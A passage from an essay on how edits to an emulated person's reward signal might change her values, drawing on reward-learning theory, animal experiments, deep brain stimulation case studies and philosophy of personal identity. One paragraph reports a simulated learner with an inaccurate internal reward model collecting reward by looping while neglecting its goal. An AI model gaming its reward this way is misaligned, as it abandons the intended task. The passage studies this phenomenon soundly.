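The learning process can't identify why a reward was high or low, so it may adjust the appeal of whatever the agent is thinking about. If Mara is thinking about a noisy pupil when the lesson turns unpleasant, she may come to like him less. An operator who meant only to put her off teaching could end up putting her off particular children, or mornings. Byrnes expects the resulting desires to be somewhat incoherent in any case. Mara might find a class appealing when she thinks of it as helping a child, but dread it when she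 thinks about it starting at nine on Monday.

#### Finders keepers

Blocking gives existing desires some protection, which Byrnes calls "Finders Keepers." Once an agent can predict a reward, no prediction error remains to drive further learning, so the first desire that predicts the reward tends to stay. In his example, a child learns that eating candy is rewarding, and years later learns that certain signals in her brain accompany the same reward. She doesn't start to crave the signals, because candy already accounts for the reward.

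Suppose the operator wants Mara to care about sales and shows her the company's sales figures during every lesson. Before any edit, teaching already predicts the full reward of 10. In Rescorla and Wagner's formula, the error is the reward minus the combined predictions of everything present. Here that is 10 − (10 + 0) = 0, so the figures gain no value. If the operator raised the reward to 16 whenever the figures appeared, the error would be 6, and both teaching and the figures would gain value. Mara would keep her old desire to teach and also develop a competing one.

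Mara's love of teaching already predicts the reward she gets from lessons, so rival values that predict the same reward don't displace it. This protection fails when the reward itself changes. Once the operator sets the reward for lessons to −5, her prediction is wrong and learning resumes.

#### Stopping too early or too late

One apparent remedy is to stop updating V by setting the learning rate α to 0. Mara's V would then remain at 10 whatever reward the operator set for lessons. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes considers this remedy for a future AI that learns as he thinks brains do. He distinguishes the process that updates beliefs about the world from the one that updates desires from reward. The agent must keep updating its beliefs to get anything important done, but the updates to its desires could in principle stop.

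If training never stops, the agent's desires fit the reward signal more and more closely, including the signal's mistakes. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. Suppose Mara's reward system detects a child's understanding mainly by the child's smile. With enough training, she may come to want smiles, which she can get more reliably by telling jokes than by teaching fractions.

Stopping the updates too early, or under-sculpting, has its own problems. The agent keeps whichever desires it had at the time, and these may depend on accidents of its history. Byrnes thinks a more serious problem is that the concepts in a desire keep changing after the desire itself has stopped changing. Suppose Mara's devotion to teaching is frozen, and twenty years later children can have arithmetic installed directly. It is unclear whether this counts as teaching, because only some of what she associates with teaching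 fits. A person, he says, would think the new case over and see how she felt about it, drawing on her innate social reactions. An agent whose desires could no longer respond might form an almost arbitrary preference, or none.

Byrnes suggests that brains pause the updates selectively, though he offers no solution. In his view, people learn compassion when others are physically present and mostly do not unlearn it when others are absent, which is why they don't gradually learn to cheat friends who are out of sight. Some learned reactions may sustain themselves. If just thinking of a spider causes alarm, the alarm seems to confirm the fear, and encounters with thousands of harmless spiders may not correct it. A value that sustained itself in this way would be harder for an operator to weaken than Mara's V in the table.

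In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes observes that people can get a reward merely by thinking, as when someone realises that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment. If picturing a lesson were enough to trigger the edited signal, Mara's thoughts could also lower her V, even if she stayed out of the classroom.

These proposals go well beyond the evidence. A sympathetic article in Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and notes that neither the anatomy nor the algorithms are fully worked out.

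### Changes that need no relearning

In every case so far, except for thoughts that trigger reward, Mara must experience the new reward before her desires change. But salt-deprived rats, as noted earlier, come to want salt without such experience. Robinson and Berridge (2013) put this to a demanding test in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They fitted twelve rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. Whenever a particular metal lever slid out of the wall, the rat received a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

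One night the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt deficiency, a state these animals had never been in. The next day they presented the salt lever again, this time without salt water. The first time it appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not increase, and they continued to ignore the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Later that day the rats tasted the salt water and mostly showed signs of enjoying it. Several days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the lever became partly repellent again, although their last taste of the salt water had been pleasant.

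The simple rule cannot produce this result. All the rats' experience of the lever had been bad, so V was negative, and on the first trial nothing had yet happened to raise it. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) explains the difference by describing two ways a brain can evaluate things. It can cache a value, storing a running total of how good or bad something has been without recording why. A cached value is quick to look up but slow to change. The brain can also remember what the thing leads to and work out what that is worth now. The rats remembered that the lever meant salt, and salt had become worth having. They could not have looked up this new value, because they had no memory of pleasant saltiness.

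*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang et al., 2009) had already proposed a formula for such changes. In Robinson and Berridge's version, the brain adds log κ to the learned reward, where κ reflects the current state of the body and brain. When the animal is in the same state as when it learned, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the learned value does not change. In severe salt deficiency, κ is so large that the sum becomes positive.

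Byrnes describes how the same thing could happen with more complicated desires. One part of the brain learns to predict what a plan will involve, such as eating salt, and another sets how many points that is worth at the moment. Suppose Mara has learned that a lesson will help a child and tire her out. If the operator reduced the points for helping a child, teaching would lose much of its appeal on Sunday night, before she had taught anything. So would coaching a team or reading to a neighbour's daughter. This would still be a reward edit, since everything she had learned would remain in place. But it would immediately affect every activity with the same outcome, while an edit to the lesson's own reward would act slowly and mainly on lessons.

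Human plans may not change as readily as the rats' reactions did. The rats were responding to an object in front of them. In earlier experiments that Robinson and Berridge cite, salt-deprived rats did not perform actions that would have got them salt until they had tasted it again while deprived. Mara's decision to sign up for another term is more like those actions than like nibbling a lever. Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that rats kept their salt appetite when researchers blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of dopamine's main targets, and concludes that other motivations may not work the same way.

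### When the rewarding person leaves

People first learn much of what they value from someone else's approval, and most continue to value it when nobody is watching. This is puzzling under the update rule, because V should fall once the approval stops. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) studied this problem in a small computer simulation.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a learner that moved around a grid of 25 squares with a few obstacles. Each step forward brought a small penalty, and a simulated caregiver gave the learner a large reward for reaching a green square. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left. An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped going to the green square, since moving now brought only penalties. Another learner had an internal model, trained while the caregiver was present to predict what the caregiver would reward. After the caregiver left,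 the model supplied rewards instead, and this learner continued to reach the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. It could also continue learning in grids with more obstacles than it had met before. In a further experiment, the caregiver rewarded the learner only when another character reached the green square, which was blocked until the learner moved a boulder. The learner continued to help after the caregiver left.

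The internal model had to be accurate. When the researchers trained it on a twelfth of the data, the learner collected more and more internal reward by going round in loops, while reaching the green square less often. Someone who has only partly absorbed a parent's or teacher's values might similarly end up satisfying a distorted version of them.

If Mara's devotion to teaching began with her own teacher's praise and she has fully internalised it, withdrawing all praise need not end it. But a reward edit is more like a caregiver who stays and starts to reward something else, which the study did not test. In the simulation, the caregiver's actual rewards replace the internal ones whenever the caregiver is present, and they also train the internal model. A learner built this way would probably follow the new rewards and internalise them. An operator could also edit the internal model directly.

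### What the models leave out

None of these learning rules distinguishes a lesson that went badly because Mara prepared it poorly from one that felt bad because the operator changed a setting. The prediction error is −15 in both cases, so the rules give Mara no way to discount a reward signal she knows is faulty.

Some models come closer to this by letting a learner assume that hidden circumstances have changed and keep a separate estimate for each. Mara could then keep one estimate for lessons before the operator interfered and another for lessons since, and return to the first when the interference stopped. Jeong and colleagues argue that models of this kind do not explain their results in mice, but the mice had to guess what had changed, and Mara could be told. The experiments on mice and rats cannot show whether telling her would stop V from falling or only stop her from drawing conclusions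 from the fall.

Principles are harder to fit into this account. Mara's belief that she owes her pupils a proper education is not a prediction that she will enjoy providing one, so an unpleasant lesson gives her no reason to think the obligation has lapsed. Byrnes would still count her commitment as a desire, because he uses that word for anything that leads an agent to choose one option over another. He regards it as almost a tautology that the brain chooses the more desirable plan. In his view, someone who says she exercised without wanting to had found a way of thinking about exercise that made it desirable on balance.

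He also suggests that pride might sustain a principle when acting on it is unpleasant. He thinks people feel pride because they constantly imagine how they would look to those they admire, and imagining approval is itself rewarding. If an edited lesson gives Mara −5 but pride in doing her duty adds 8, her V would settle at 3 and she would keep teaching, with less pleasure than before. To turn her against teaching, the operator would also have to find and edit the source of the pride.

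A reader who replied to Byrnes's essay on sculpting doubts that innate social rewards explain so much of morality. The reader argues that people also learn values from their culture and extend them by reasoning, and that with enough exposure the conclusions change what people feel. The reader cites utilitarianism, whose very general compassion hardly anyone felt before the 18th century but some people now feel viscerally. If the reader is right, reward shapes what Mara believes is worthwhile, but her conclusions on reflection can also change what she finds rewarding.

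The disagreement matters for how much an operator could achieve through reward alone. If Mara's sense of obligation depends on regularly feeling pride, the operator can erode it by withholding that feeling. If it rests on reasons she can go back to, the operator might remove every pleasure she takes in teaching and she would still prepare for the eleventh lesson, even while dreading it.

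## What happens to people whose reward circuits are altered?

Doctors alter people's reward circuits with electrodes and drugs, though nobody can set a living person's reward to an exact value such as −5. Some of these patients have described the results. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant thin electrodes in the brain and run wires under the skin to a battery-powered stimulator below the collarbone. A doctor can then adjust the current or switch it off. One common target in psychiatric patients is the nucleus accumbens, which receives much of the brain's dopamine.

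The doctor's position is a little like the operator's. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) point out in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* that patients can stop taking a pill or ignore a therapist's advice, but largely depend on the doctor for the settings of a stimulator. The comparison with Mara is otherwise loose. These patients were ill and had agreed to treatment, and many wanted their minds to change. An electrode also can't single out one activity, as Sunday's edit singled out lessons. The cases still help show whether people's cravings, moods or considered values changed, and whether the change ended when the current or the drug was stopped.

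### A taste for Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr B., a 59-year-old man who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) for 46 years. People with OCD have recurring unwanted thoughts, or feel driven to repeat acts such as checking and hand-washing. Mr B. scored 33 on a standard symptom scale, which is extremely severe. Surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens in December 2006. Within six months, with behavioural therapy added, his score had fallen to 8.

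He had never cared much about music, and his taste had stayed the same for decades: the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and some Dutch-language songs. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and it moved him deeply. He bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years played almost nothing else, without tiring of it. But whenever the stimulators ran down or were accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash without noticing and played his old favourites again.

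Mantione and colleagues think the immediate return of the old taste suggests that stimulation directly caused the new one. The simple update rule does not explain this well, because if stimulation had raised Mr B.'s V for Cash's songs a little with each listening, V would still have been high when the battery died. He would have put on another Cash record and been disappointed. The salt-deprived rats are a closer match, because their interest in a lever depended on the state of their bodies at the time. Mr B.'s love of Cash may have depended on stimulation in the same way, even after several years.

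The effect could also have been indirect. While stimulated, Mr B. felt so confident that he called himself "Mr. B. II", and he imagined himself as the hero of a film when Cash's songs played. Mantione and colleagues suggest that the music may have suited this new self-image. If his confidence faded along with the battery, the music may have stopped suiting him. A few accidental interruptions to one man's stimulation aren't enough to show whether the effect was direct or indirect.

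Either way, the change seems to have been in what Mr B. enjoyed and sought out, not in what he valued. When he went back to the Rolling Stones, he apparently did not feel the sense of lapse that Frankfurt expects in someone who cares about something. Strikingly, his old taste was still there after years of little use.

His personality is harder to assess. He also took part, under the name Adrian, in the study reported in *Becoming more oneself?* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2017). He said that he had changed completely within minutes of the stimulator being on, and that he was now closer to the man he would have become if his OCD had not begun at 13. His wife was glad that he suffered less, but felt, "This is not the man I married." She said that he talked to strangers in shops and did not notice when he was annoying people. The couple tried other settings, but his compulsions came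 back at once, so his doctors could not relieve them without also making him more talkative than she wanted.

### Asking for a happier setting

Mood can follow the stimulation current much more closely than musical taste did. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and an anxiety disorder who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. When his stimulator needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10.

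| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts, which left him at a roughly normal level of both. The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up because he felt he needed to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall. The man gave in but later stopped coming to his check-ups.

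Synofzik and two colleagues discussed the case in a 2012 article, "How Happy Is Too Happy?" They saw nothing necessarily unethical in using electrodes to make people happier, but they objected that the treatment was very expensive and that nobody had shown it would benefit patients.

The man made his request at 3 volts, when he felt fine but not euphoric. He remembered how 4 volts had felt and wanted some of that feeling back. That is an ordinary preference learned from experience, and there is no sign that he had begun to care about different things. If an operator let Mara feel wonderful for five minutes, she might well make the same request the next morning, even though the operator had not edited any of her values.

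A patient who controls her own stimulation can end up much worse off. Nautilus also recounts the case, published in 1986, of a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She had a device for adjusting the stimulation and discovered that it felt erotic. Over two years she spent whole days pressing the button, with the power turned up almost to full. She lost interest in her husband and children, often neglected to wash, and developed an irregular heartbeat several times. By the time her family pushed her into seeking help, she had an open sore on the finger she used for the controls.

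This was a strong craving, but it is less clear from her behaviour whether her values changed too. She may have stopped thinking that her family mattered, or she may have still thought so while she pressed the button, like Frankfurt's addict who hates his own craving.

### Manic or bedridden

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease. He had received electrical stimulation for three years in the subthalamic nucleus, a small brain structure that helps to control movement. His doctors could find no stimulation setting that gave him both sound judgement and a working body.

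When the current was high enough for the patient to move tolerably well and manage everyday tasks, he was manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts. A mood stabiliser didn't help, and he was no longer mentally competent. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood became normal and he regained his insight and judgement, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed.

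No setting left him both mobile and clear-headed. In their later article, Leentjens and colleagues explain that the range of usable settings had narrowed gradually as the disease progressed, until only two options remained. He could live in a nursing home, bedridden and clear-headed, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, mobile and manic.

The doctors considered him competent to make the decision while he was not being stimulated, and in that state he chose stimulation. As he wished, they had him legally committed to a chronic ward of the regional psychiatric hospital.

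He may have accepted the mania because he wanted to get out of bed and look after himself, not because he valued being manic. If so, turning the current up served a value he already held with it turned down. But once it was back up, he could no longer competently reconsider his decision. Which state's decision should have counted is a separate question, but the case shows that stimulation can alter a person's capacity to judge their own treatment.

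His judgement came back when the doctors adjusted the current after three years of treatment, but the adjustment could not undo what he had done while manic, which had wrecked his finances and left him in debt. Restoring Mara's original reward settings would likewise not undo whatever she had done in the meantime, such as resigning from her job or quarrelling with a pupil's parents.

This case is less like Sunday's edit than the previous ones, because the doctors were trying to change movement, not reward. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* explains that the movement circuits they target lie next to circuits for emotion and thought, so the current may affect those too.

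### Gambling, buying and sex on dopamine drugs

Most people with Parkinson's disease take drugs long before they are offered brain electrodes. These drugs include levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, and dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors. Neither kind of drug targets a particular activity, yet some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

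The best-known figures come from a study that Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published in 2010. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers randomly selected 3,090 patients during routine visits to specialist clinics in the United States and Canada and interviewed them about those four behaviours. A drug manufacturer supported the work. The Los Angeles Times' *Parkinson's meds and compulsive behavior a strong link* (2010) reports that 13.6 per cent of patients on these drugs showed clear signs of at least one such disorder.

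That figure alone can't show that the drugs are responsible, since the disease itself might cause compulsions. But in *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease*, 168 newly diagnosed patients who had not yet taken any medication had such symptoms about as often as 143 healthy people. Gambling symptoms affected 1.2 per cent of the patients and 0.7 per cent of the healthy group, and compulsive buying affected 3.0 and 2.1 per cent. Eating symptoms were more common in the healthy group.

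Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, studied patients in Luxembourg and found signs of an impulse control disorder in 15.4 per cent of the 253 taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9 per cent of the 217 who were not. Age at diagnosis made little difference, and sex made none. They also followed 156 patients for two years, during which these signs became more common among those on agonists. The study did not assign the drugs at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, these findings and the result in untreated patients together make it likely that the drugs cause much of the problem.

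The compulsions often fade when doctors reduce or replace the drugs, according to *Binge Eating in Parkinson's Disease*. A European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, also found that most of the behaviours were more common among people taking agonists than among people who had stopped. Because the survey compared different people at one time, it is weaker evidence of recovery than a study that followed the same patients after they stopped the drug. It found at least one such behaviour in about 45 per cent of patients, but it also counted excessive hobbies and overuse of Parkinson's medication.

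Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira (2026), in *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease*, link the compulsions to agonists' effect on dopamine receptors in the reward pathways. One possible mechanism, based on the update rule, is that a drug that keeps the receptors active might mask the drop in dopamine firing after a missed reward, so V would stay high and a gambler would learn too little from losing. None of these studies tested that idea, and it would not explain why the same drug leads one patient to gamble compulsively and another to shop compulsively.

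What happens may depend partly on the patient's history. *Binge Eating in Parkinson's Disease* lists several characteristics that researchers have linked to compulsions, including an impulsive personality and a personal or family history of addiction. It also lists male sex, although Binck and colleagues found that sex made no difference. If history does matter, an operator who turned up the dopamine in Mara's emulation would need to know a good deal about her to predict the result.

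These patients had acquired cravings, or stronger ones than before. The researchers were looking for compulsions, so their figures don't show whether anyone's values had changed. A man who gambles away his savings and is horrified by it has kept his values but lost control of his behaviour. Another man might gamble because he decided, while on the drug, that he had always been too cautious and that risk made life worth living. Each man would count as one case in the statistics, and as recovered if he stopped gambling on a lower dose.

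Stimulating the reward circuit can also make people more careful. Heldmann, Berding and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Brain Stimulation of Nucleus Accumbens Region in Alcoholism Affects Reward Processing*, tested a 38-year-old man with severe alcohol addiction on a gambling task. His choices were less risky with the current on than off. Yet *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports that patients with OCD became more impulsive and careless during stimulation. One man is too few to explain the difference, but an electrode's location does not seem to be enough to predict how it will affect someone's choices.

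### More oneself, or less?

To find out whether patients' values have changed, someone has to ask them. De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people receiving stimulation of the nucleus accumbens for OCD, 6 to 91 months after their operations. Thirteen said they had become more themselves, four said they had not changed, and one woman felt she had become less herself.

A patient called Lea said that for years her compulsions had come first and she had been somewhere behind them. She still had some compulsions, but now she came first. Another patient, Peter, said that his opinions had not changed, although his life was unrecognisable. He would wonder "Is that me?" when he heard himself accept an invitation.

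De Haan and colleagues conclude that stimulation mostly changed how people behaved and dealt with others, and did not change their convictions or outlook. Some patients began to complain about things that had annoyed them for years. On this reading, stimulation removed something that had kept people from acting on their values, which is almost the opposite of what the operator does to Mara.

One of their own interviews doesn't fit so well. Before the operation, Janet helped everyone around her and let unkind remarks pass, because keeping a friendship mattered more to her than how she felt. Afterwards she stopped letting them pass, and she lost friends. She said that if she ended up with none, there was nothing she could do about it. She also lost much of her interest in other people, and could no longer concentrate on a book or paint as she used to. This sounds like more than a change in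 manner, because she now gave friendship less weight when deciding what to do. Bratman sees values as policies about what to treat as a reason, and on that view this is a change of value.

Janet disliked some of these changes but thought that they probably showed who she really was, and that OCD had made her adapt too much to others. She could be right, but stimulation may also have made her care less about people and mind this change less. De Haan and colleagues raise this worry about other patients, whose state they compare to that of drunk people, who seldom see their condition as a problem until they are sober.

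Other changes felt alien from the start, and some of those were reversible. One woman's sex drive rose so sharply that she felt as if someone else were standing next to her and having the desires. Her therapist found a better setting and the feeling went away. "Now it's me again," she said. She rejected the new desire, so by Frankfurt's test it was never one of her values. She was also the one who felt less herself overall, because she had become short-tempered and could no longer do several things at once. A therapist who had known her since she was 15 agreed that this was not like her.

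The interviews have limits. De Haan and colleagues chose patients for variety, sometimes on a therapist's recommendation, so 13 out of 18 is not an estimate of how common the experience is. The patients also had behavioural therapy, and anyone freed from decades of compulsions might feel transformed, whatever the treatment. Nine of them judged the changes against their memory of themselves before the illness, which for one man went back to his last year of primary school.

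A later study, *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, interviewed carers as well as patients, and both said the patients had become more themselves. The paper rejects the term "personality change" and argues that treatment lets the self develop and emerge. This claim seems hard to disprove when the illness began in childhood, because any new trait can be called part of a self that never had a chance to appear.

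People with depression can often make a better comparison with who they were before the illness. Most of the patients in *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* had fallen ill as adults, so they and their families could remember an earlier adult self. The researchers nevertheless warn against expecting years of depression to leave no mark.

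People relieved of an illness still have to work out what to do with their lives. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who treats depression by stimulating a different part of the brain, told Nautilus about a patient with a past alcohol problem who went home and waited for the electrodes to make her feel intoxicated. Mayberg had to explain that there was nothing to wait for. The treatment had reduced her symptoms, and she had to find something to put in their place.

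### How strong is the evidence for personality change?

Stories like Janet's and Adrian's have strongly influenced philosophers, perhaps too strongly. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, searched more than 1,535 articles for evidence that stimulation changes personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy or the self. They found many theoretical discussions of such changes but few first-hand studies of patients. They thought ethicists had repeated the claim until nobody questioned it.

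The criticism seems fair about frequency. A handful of memorable patients cannot show how often stimulation changes people, and doctors are more likely to write up a man who develops a love of Johnny Cash's music than one whose taste stays the same. But a single well-documented case can show that a change is possible, as with the Dutch patient who lost his judgement under one setting and regained it under another. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) take a middle position, which their subtitle describes as deflating the bubble without bursting it. They agree that ethicists should match their claims to the evidence.

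Another difficulty is that Gilbert and colleagues put six different things under one heading. Mr B.'s taste in music, the Dutch patient's competence and Janet's indifference to her friends are different kinds of change, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The 2025 review *Deep Brain Stimulation* acknowledges that personality itself has no agreed definition.

In *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, clinicians replying to Gilbert and colleagues point out that Parkinson's disease itself affects mood, motivation and judgement, and that the drugs for it can too. A family that notices a change after the operation may be seeing the disease progress. A real effect of the stimulation is also easy to mistake for the illness.

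De Haan and colleagues cite a study that compared 40 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and three months after it. The patients had become more impulsive, more self-centred and less persistent. Relatives described them as less thoughtful and more likely to act on the spur of the moment, but the patients did not report these changes. It seems unlikely that the disease alone had such an effect in three months, though it may also be too soon to tell whether the changes will last. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and relatives described new irritability, selfishness or euphoria after treatment began. Some of these changes disappeared within a few months. Others remained, including some that exaggerated traits the patient had already developed during the illness.

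## Does a person survive a change of values?

Adrian's wife said he was not the man she had married, but she did not mean that her husband had died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out that remarks like hers assume survival, because someone has to go on existing to become a different sort of person. But the philosopher Parfit (1984) notes in *Reasons and Persons* that, on some views, a great enough change of character would end one person's existence and replace them with someone else.

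Suppose the operator edits Mara's values once, so that she wakes on Monday caring about sales figures instead of teaching, or makes a different edit every Sunday for a year. The main theories of personal identity differ on whether she survives, and in most of them her values matter less than one might expect.

### Locke and the brave officer

Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. He concluded that a person's identity reaches back as far as her consciousness of past thoughts and actions, which most readers take to mean her memory. What she is made of does not matter, so if someone cut off Locke's little finger and his consciousness went with it, the finger would be the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* describes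 a better-known case, in which a prince's soul enters a cobbler's body with all its thoughts, and the prince lives on there.

Values have almost no role in Locke's theory of personal identity. Locke says that a self can feel pleasure and pain and so is concerned for itself, but he does not require it to keep caring about anything else. After the value edit, Mara still remembers thirty years of teaching, so by Locke's test she is still the person who taught. But if she could no longer remember her first year in the classroom, then by the same test she would not be the person who taught that class.

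Locke's memory test implies that a person did not do what they cannot remember doing. That is hard to accept, because people constantly forget things they did. Parfit, for example, could not remember putting on his shirt one morning, although he certainly had. In the eighteenth century Thomas Reid showed that the theory also contradicts itself. He imagined a boy who was beaten for robbing an orchard, grew up to capture an enemy flag in his first battle, and later became a general. The officer remembered the beating. The general remembered capturing the flag but had forgotten the beating. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. This is a contradiction, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

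Reid also thought that Locke had confused a fact with the evidence for it. Mara's memory of teaching the boy to subtract is good evidence that she taught him, but it doesn't make her his teacher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*, Reid thought memory was neither necessary nor sufficient for being the same person. He held that a person's identity is exact and has no degrees, unlike the identity of a ship or a tree, which is partly a matter of convenient speech.

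If Reid is right, value edits alone would not threaten Mara's survival, however many there were. But it becomes hard to say what would, or how anyone would know. Parfit objects that if a person is something separate from her brain and experiences, one such thing could replace another while she was reading a page, and nobody would notice, including her.

### Links and chains

Parfit keeps Locke's idea and repairs it in two ways. He counts direct links other than memory, such as the link between an intention and the act that carries it out, or the persistence of a belief, desire or character trait. He also lets the links form chains. The general doesn't remember the beating, but he remembers being an officer who did.

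Parfit defines psychological connectedness as having particular direct psychological links. Someone today may have several thousand such links to someone yesterday, or only one, which would be too few to make the two the same person. Connectedness is strong if the number of links over a day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Under his Psychological Criterion, someone today is the same person as someone in the past if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and, to deal with copies, nobody else is also continuous with the earlier person.

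Values count on this theory, but only among many other things. The edit breaks the links involving Mara's love of teaching. She still has her memories, her friendships, her sense of humour and her plan to ring her sister on Tuesday, so far more than half the links remain and she has survived. One could give a central value more weight than a memory of breakfast, and Parfit already sets aside abilities that everyone shares, such as speaking and swimming, when he asks how much of one person remains in another. But a single value would have to outweigh about half of everything else in her mind before losing it could end her.

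### Fourteen edits

A long series of edits is different. Suppose 1,000 direct links hold over a normal day, so that strong connectedness requires 500. Each Sunday the operator's edit destroys 5 per cent of Mara's links at random, old and new alike, and during the week she forms new ones. Leaving ordinary forgetting aside, the number of links to the original Mara after n edits is

1,000 × 0.95^n

After thirteen edits 513 of the original links remain, and after fourteen only 488 do (0.95^14 ≈ 0.49), so Mara is no longer strongly connected to who she was on the first Sunday. But each edit keeps 950 of the links between that week's Sunday and Monday, so the chain of strong connections is unbroken. If the cause is acceptable, the Psychological Criterion implies that she is still the same person after fourteen edits, or after five hundred.

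The 5 per cent figure is invented, and the result also depends on which links the operator destroys. The table compares random damage with two other patterns. In one, each edit destroys 50 original links that earlier edits spared. In the other, the operator keeps rewriting the same 50.

| Edits | Original links left: random damage | Original links left: new targets each time | Original links left: same targets each time |
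|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| 10 | 599 | 500 | 950 |
| 14 | 488 | 300 | 950 |
| 20 | 358 | 0 | 950 |
| 52 | 69 | 0 | 950 |

An operator who switched Mara's reward system back and forth between teaching and sales figures would follow the last pattern. By this count, a year of such resets would do no more harm than a single reset.

Parfit would not be content with the count, because he thinks that connectedness matters as well as continuity. He imagines learning that in two days he will remember nothing that happened before tomorrow. Continuity of memory would be intact, but most people would still be horrified. Desires matter to him in a similar way. He cares now about achieving certain aims, so he would regret having them replaced, and he does not want a life in which his concerns continually fluctuate. Mara's year of switching would be such a life, although she would keep 95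 per cent of her links throughout.

### Does it matter what caused the change?

The Psychological Criterion requires psychological continuity to have the right kind of cause, and Parfit describes three versions of this requirement. The Narrow version allows only the normal cause, the Wide version allows any reliable cause, and the Widest version allows any cause.

Parfit imagines a climber to show why someone might insist on the normal cause. The climber falls and is knocked unconscious, and his companion later tells him what he shouted just before the fall. Years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but he seems to remember it only because his companion told him, so this is not a real memory. The Narrow version treats character similarly. Someone's character can change radically and still be continuous if the change comes from her own efforts, from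 growing older or from a natural response to experience. It is not continuous if the change is radical, unwanted and due to "direct tampering with the brain".

The value edit is a clear case of tampering, so on the Narrow version it breaks the continuity of Mara's character. Whether it also ends her life depends on how much continuity of other kinds she needs to survive. The reward edit is harder to classify. The operator tampers with r, but V then falls because her lessons have become unpleasant, and losing interest in unpleasant work is a natural response to experience. The operator did arrange that experience, but so does a head teacher who makes a job miserable, and nobody would say that a teacher who lost interest under him had a discontinuous character. The Narrow version does not settle how far back in the causes of a value change to look for tampering.

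The three versions also give different results when an operator preserves a value. Suppose Mara would have stopped loving teaching by now if the operator had not restored the feeling every night. On the Narrow version, the link between her love of teaching on Sunday and on Monday does not count. On the Wide version, it counts if the procedure is reliable. On the Widest version, it counts even if the procedure is unreliable and just happened to work.

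Parfit prefers the two wider versions and compares a cause like the operator to an artificial eye. If a lens and a small computer gave a blind man accurate visual experiences, someone might insist that he was not really seeing, but those experiences would be just as good as sight. This is persuasive as an answer about survival, since it is hard to believe that Mara is any less alive on Monday because the operator maintained one of her desires. But it does not follow that the desire is her own in the sense that matters for agency.

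### Fear of tomorrow's pain

Bernard Williams doubted that survival depends on psychological links at all, but one case in his paper *The Self and the Future* (1970) suggests that it does. A machine gives each of two people, A and B, the other's memories and character. Beforehand, the experimenter says that he will give one of the resulting people $100,000 and torture the other, and he asks A and B to choose selfishly which body should get which. Suppose A asks for the money to go to B's body, and the experimenter does the opposite. The person in B's body will remember making that choice and complain that he did not get what he wanted. A therefore seems to have moved into B's body, and to have been wise to ask for the money to go there.

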